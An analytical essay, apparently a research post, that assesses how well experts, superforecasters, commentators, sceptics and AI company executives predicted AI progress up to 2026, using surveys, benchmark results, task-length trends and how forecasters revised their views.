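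The pilot survey on whether AI progress will triple in speed can't add much evidence about which forecasters are reliable. It sampled only eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, 2025), and nobody will know the outcome for years.

Knowing about AI seems to help somewhat with forecasting benchmark scores, but nobody has shown that it helps with forecasting the automation of AI development.

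### What averaging can fix

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over another. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

The median of a group's forecasts is useful when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose five people predict benchmark scores of 30%, 45%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the result is 60%. Their average error is 19 points, but the median is off by only 10. If they instead predict 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 50%, and the result is 80%, their average error is 45 points and the median is also off by 45. Taking the median doesn't help when everyone is too low, as most participants were on AI.

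Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule but no better than the trend rule.

This result is humbling, but the rules had an easier task because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result also covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI scores.

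AI models may soon be useful forecasters. They now do about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test built from real forecasting questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The evidence supports a tie more than an AI lead, and the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The forecasting organisation Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI.

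### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys about AI with a fixed panel of computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and superforecasters. It also surveys the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as finding out what these groups believe and why. The surveys will run until 2028, so they should eventually show which panel members are consistently accurate.

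The Forecasting Research Institute devoted its survey of November and December 2025 to AI research and development. It asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, because coding ability may indicate how much AI can help improve AI. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

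That is a serious mistake for a forecast about the next five years, but the test was tiny. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems at the time. The best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than their combined total. The experts' 14% equaled about two problems.

The panel has also been too cautious on other measures that can already be checked. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

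| Question | Median or typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

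Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He mainly checked questions he had answered himself, so this isn't a ranking of the whole panel. The errors are also related, since better coding agents raise scores, task lengths and revenue together.

The task-length forecast is the most surprising because the panel made it in April and May 2026, when the recent trend was well known. The panel predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours, which implied a doubling about every 216 days. METR estimated that task length had recently been doubling every 129 days, a pace that would have given 5.9 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that an early version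 of Claude Mythos had almost reached the experts' figure before the survey closed.

The panel's longer forecasts look even more cautious. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts seem to have expected each doubling to take more than three years after 2026. This estimate is rough because the 3.4-hour and 2030 medians may come from different people. If the 129-day pace continued from the April baseline, AI would pass eight hours in late February 2027.

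### Why commentators seemed to expect too much

Public predictions suggest almost the opposite. Most forecasts about 2025 in Jessica Taylor's yearly collection overestimated AI. Of the twelve that Taylor graded, one was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated how well language models would handle an awkward word puzzle.

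The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they cover different people and claims. The panel estimated particular scores, while the people in Taylor's collection chose what to predict, and several made spectacular predictions. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Another forecaster expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months.

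Some failed predictions were nearly right. The commentator teortaxesTex predicted that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would run on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025, and one arrived in the fourth. Others missed by much more, such as a forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge on which the best score was about 37%.

Taylor also recorded several predictions that AI would be able to do essentially every job by the end of 2026. David Patterson gave "zero chance" of missing that goal. The deadline is the end of this month, and the prediction will almost certainly fail. If it does, his "zero chance", taken literally, would give him a log score of minus infinity, and his average would stay at minus infinity however accurate his later predictions were.

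The State of AI Report has a longer and more varied record. Its strict success rate is 48%, but with 69 forecasts, sampling error alone gives a range of about 36% to 60%. The rate is also weak evidence of skill unless we know how likely each event looked beforehand, and there is no rival group to compare it with on the same questions.

The report's predictions were most accurate about what companies would do, with seven full hits out of ten. They were least accurate about investment and geopolitics, with two out of eight combined. A difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and more often once we account for having picked the best and worst topics to compare. The report says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training one model within a year, but that took longer.

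Only a few of the State of AI Report's predictions were about AI doing research. In 2023 it predicted that "self-improving" agents would beat the best existing results in a complex environment within a year, which it later marked as a miss. Its 2024 prediction about an AI-written paper came true. In 2025 it predicted that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish, and it graded this as partial because experts disagreed about the significance of the reported discoveries. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes a much harder forecast, not yet due, that an autonomous AI team will choose its own research agenda and beat human-led model research with the same time and computing power.

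Small collections can make forecasters look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and found only one correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two of the four misses, by Musk and Amodei, were also in Taylor's collection, so the two sources partly count the same failures twice. A third miss was Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. That verdict seems harsh for programming, since AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025.

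### How the sceptics did

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, published 25 predictions at the start of 2025. In the 17 he was most confident about, he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would not arrive, that AI would keep making up answers and making reasoning mistakes, and that agents would be "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 as correct.

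Most of that success holds up. Taylor independently marked as correct the prediction that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, also found that agents had disappointed. His *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes one agent that spent fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a menu on a property website.

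Newport complained that kinds of work other than programming had no equivalent of Claude Code or Codex, but programming matters more than any other kind of work for automating AI development. Marcus's prediction is rated "met on time" as he wrote it, because he allowed for narrow uses. It would have badly misled a reader who took it to mean that agents would achieve little inside AI companies.

Many of the 17 predictions were also easy. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI*, Marcus (2025) predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, power use would rise and AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. An informed person who gave each of the 17 a 95% chance would have expected about 16 to come true. The 95% is an assumption, and some of the predictions were less obvious when Musk was promising superhuman AI within the year. Still, mostly predicting that things will stay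 the same is close to following the no-change rule, which was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament but gives no warning of change.

Marcus's predictions were less accurate where AI progressed fastest. According to Todd, he dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction of rapid AI progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most experts also expected this to take much longer, with a median date of about 2054 in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so his Brier score for that forecast is 0.86 if the solution holds up.

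Marcus's predictions for 2026 have a mixed record so far. He expected AI to be an issue in the US midterm elections, and opposition to data centres did become a campaign issue. His prediction that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027 is not yet due. He also thought people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but he added that valuations might rise before they fell and gave no date for the fall, so this prediction can't be scored. He expected to be less accurate than in 2025 because the field had become more open to new ideas.

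Taylor G. Lunt, a programmer who disagreed with *AI 2027*, made predictions that bear more directly on AI development. Lunt (2025) predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that by the end of 2027 AI would not substantially speed up software projects, outperform most AI researchers or programmers, or be "meaningfully self-improving". Lunt estimated that AI raised personal productivity by less than 25% and thought people who reported much larger gains were mistaken.

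Lunt expected language models to plateau until developers changed their design. The main reason was a distinction between "shallow" thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, and "deep" thinking, which makes new and useful connections. A language model processes each word fragment through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and cannot go back to an earlier layer. It can write out its reasoning and reread it, but Lunt considered this a poor substitute for holding many half-formed ideas in mind.

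The prediction about software speed is not yet due. It fitted the evidence well in 2025, when METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed developers down. It looks weaker now that AI has plausibly more than doubled individual productivity at Anthropic, though ordinary software companies may have gained much less.

Lunt also predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The proofs of 2026 contradict that on any ordinary reading, so the verdict is already "missed". Lunt did correctly expect AI to work on well-specified tasks for much longer without supervision. Lunt wrote of the predictions as a whole, "I can't prove anything. I'm just guessing."

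### Company insiders

People at AI companies see unreleased models and know how their colleagues use them. They also benefit when investors, customers and recruits expect rapid progress. Both this knowledge and this incentive could affect their forecasts, and the available cases don't separate the two effects very well.

| Insider | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Missed for all code, a year late at Anthropic |
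| Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive | An agent matches a mid-level engineer in 2025 | About five months late |
| Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Soon all data will be synthetic | Missed |
| Musk, head of xAI | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher | Eight hours of autonomous work by mid-2026 | Nearly five months early |
| OpenAI | A research intern by September 2026 | Met on time, by its own measurements |
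| OpenAI | Very small discoveries in 2026, larger ones from 2028 | Larger ones came in 2026 |

All four chief executives predicted too much too soon, while the researcher and the two company statements did not. Executives' casual remarks may deserve less trust than forecasts that staff have worked out carefully. But seven cases are too few to establish this, especially when journalists and critics helped choose which ones became famous. Anthropic's formal prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 would also be a counterexample if it fails, which seems likely.

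Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. Amodei's 90% prediction took 18 months to come true at Anthropic, the end of that range. But the range is wide enough to fit many outcomes, and Todd proposed it after seeing the results. It also can't be applied to a claim like Altman's, which had no clear date.

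Amodei misjudged his own company, Anthropic, despite having inside information. Greenblatt, an outsider, came much closer on the same question, though he forecast seven months later and had spoken privately with Anthropic's staff. Schrittwieser's forecast could have been made from public information, since METR's published trend gave a similar date.

Careful outsiders more often predicted progress that was too slow. Greenblatt underestimated how fast task lengths would grow, and his forecast of this year's speedup in research looks too low for Anthropic. The main exception was the AI Futures Project, whose scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Outsiders have interests too, because a commentator known for scepticism or alarm has a public position to defend. The safest conclusion is that chief executives' dates have tended to be too early and expert surveys' dates too late, but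 it is unclear how much of either error comes from self-interest.

### Do good forecasters admit mistakes?

In general forecasting, past success predicts future success. Sarma and colleagues cite a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which organisers identified people who then substantially outperformed others. The evidence on AI forecasting is thin. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and then underestimated progress in 2026, but two years of results can't show whether skill lasts.

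Forecasters' beliefs about the distant future are also a poor guide to their short-range accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 benchmarks than other forecasters.

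Revising a forecast can make it worse, so willingness to revise is not a sure sign of reliability. In August 2025, after GPT-5 fell short of the fastest trends, Greenblatt lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. Kokotajlo also pushed his dates back that year. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included his remark that his timelines had been "longer than 2027" even at publication, and reported that imminent artificial general intelligence was "out of vogue".

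Progress was probably speeding up just as opinion shifted toward expecting slower progress. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to about October 2025. By spring 2026, Greenblatt expected faster automation than before, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the group's dates for an automated coder earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again in August.

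These reversals can be consistent with good forecasting, because a good forecaster shouldn't expect their next revision to go up or down on average. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance but thinks next year's estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 20%. Those average 35%, so the estimate should already be 35%. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a worse sign, because they suggest that the forecaster keeps responding too little to the evidence.

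Expert opinion may have this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Two surveys are too few to establish a habit, though, and while 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point.

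The improvement among machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest is the best evidence that correcting mistakes helps. Todd also describes two errors in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. When scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He believes his forecasts improved once he corrected both errors, though this is his own assessment.

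Cotra's revision also looks like an improvement. If the recent trend in time horizons continues, the figure at the end of December will be closer to her later guess than to her January median.

Admitting mistakes does not by itself make someone accurate. Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors' willingness to fund OpenAI, then suggested that AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has reviewed his dated predictions from 2018 every January, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh update. Amodei, by contrast, defended his forecast about code when it came due. Nobody has compared forecasters who review their errors with similar forecasters who don't, and the second group leaves far fewer records to check.
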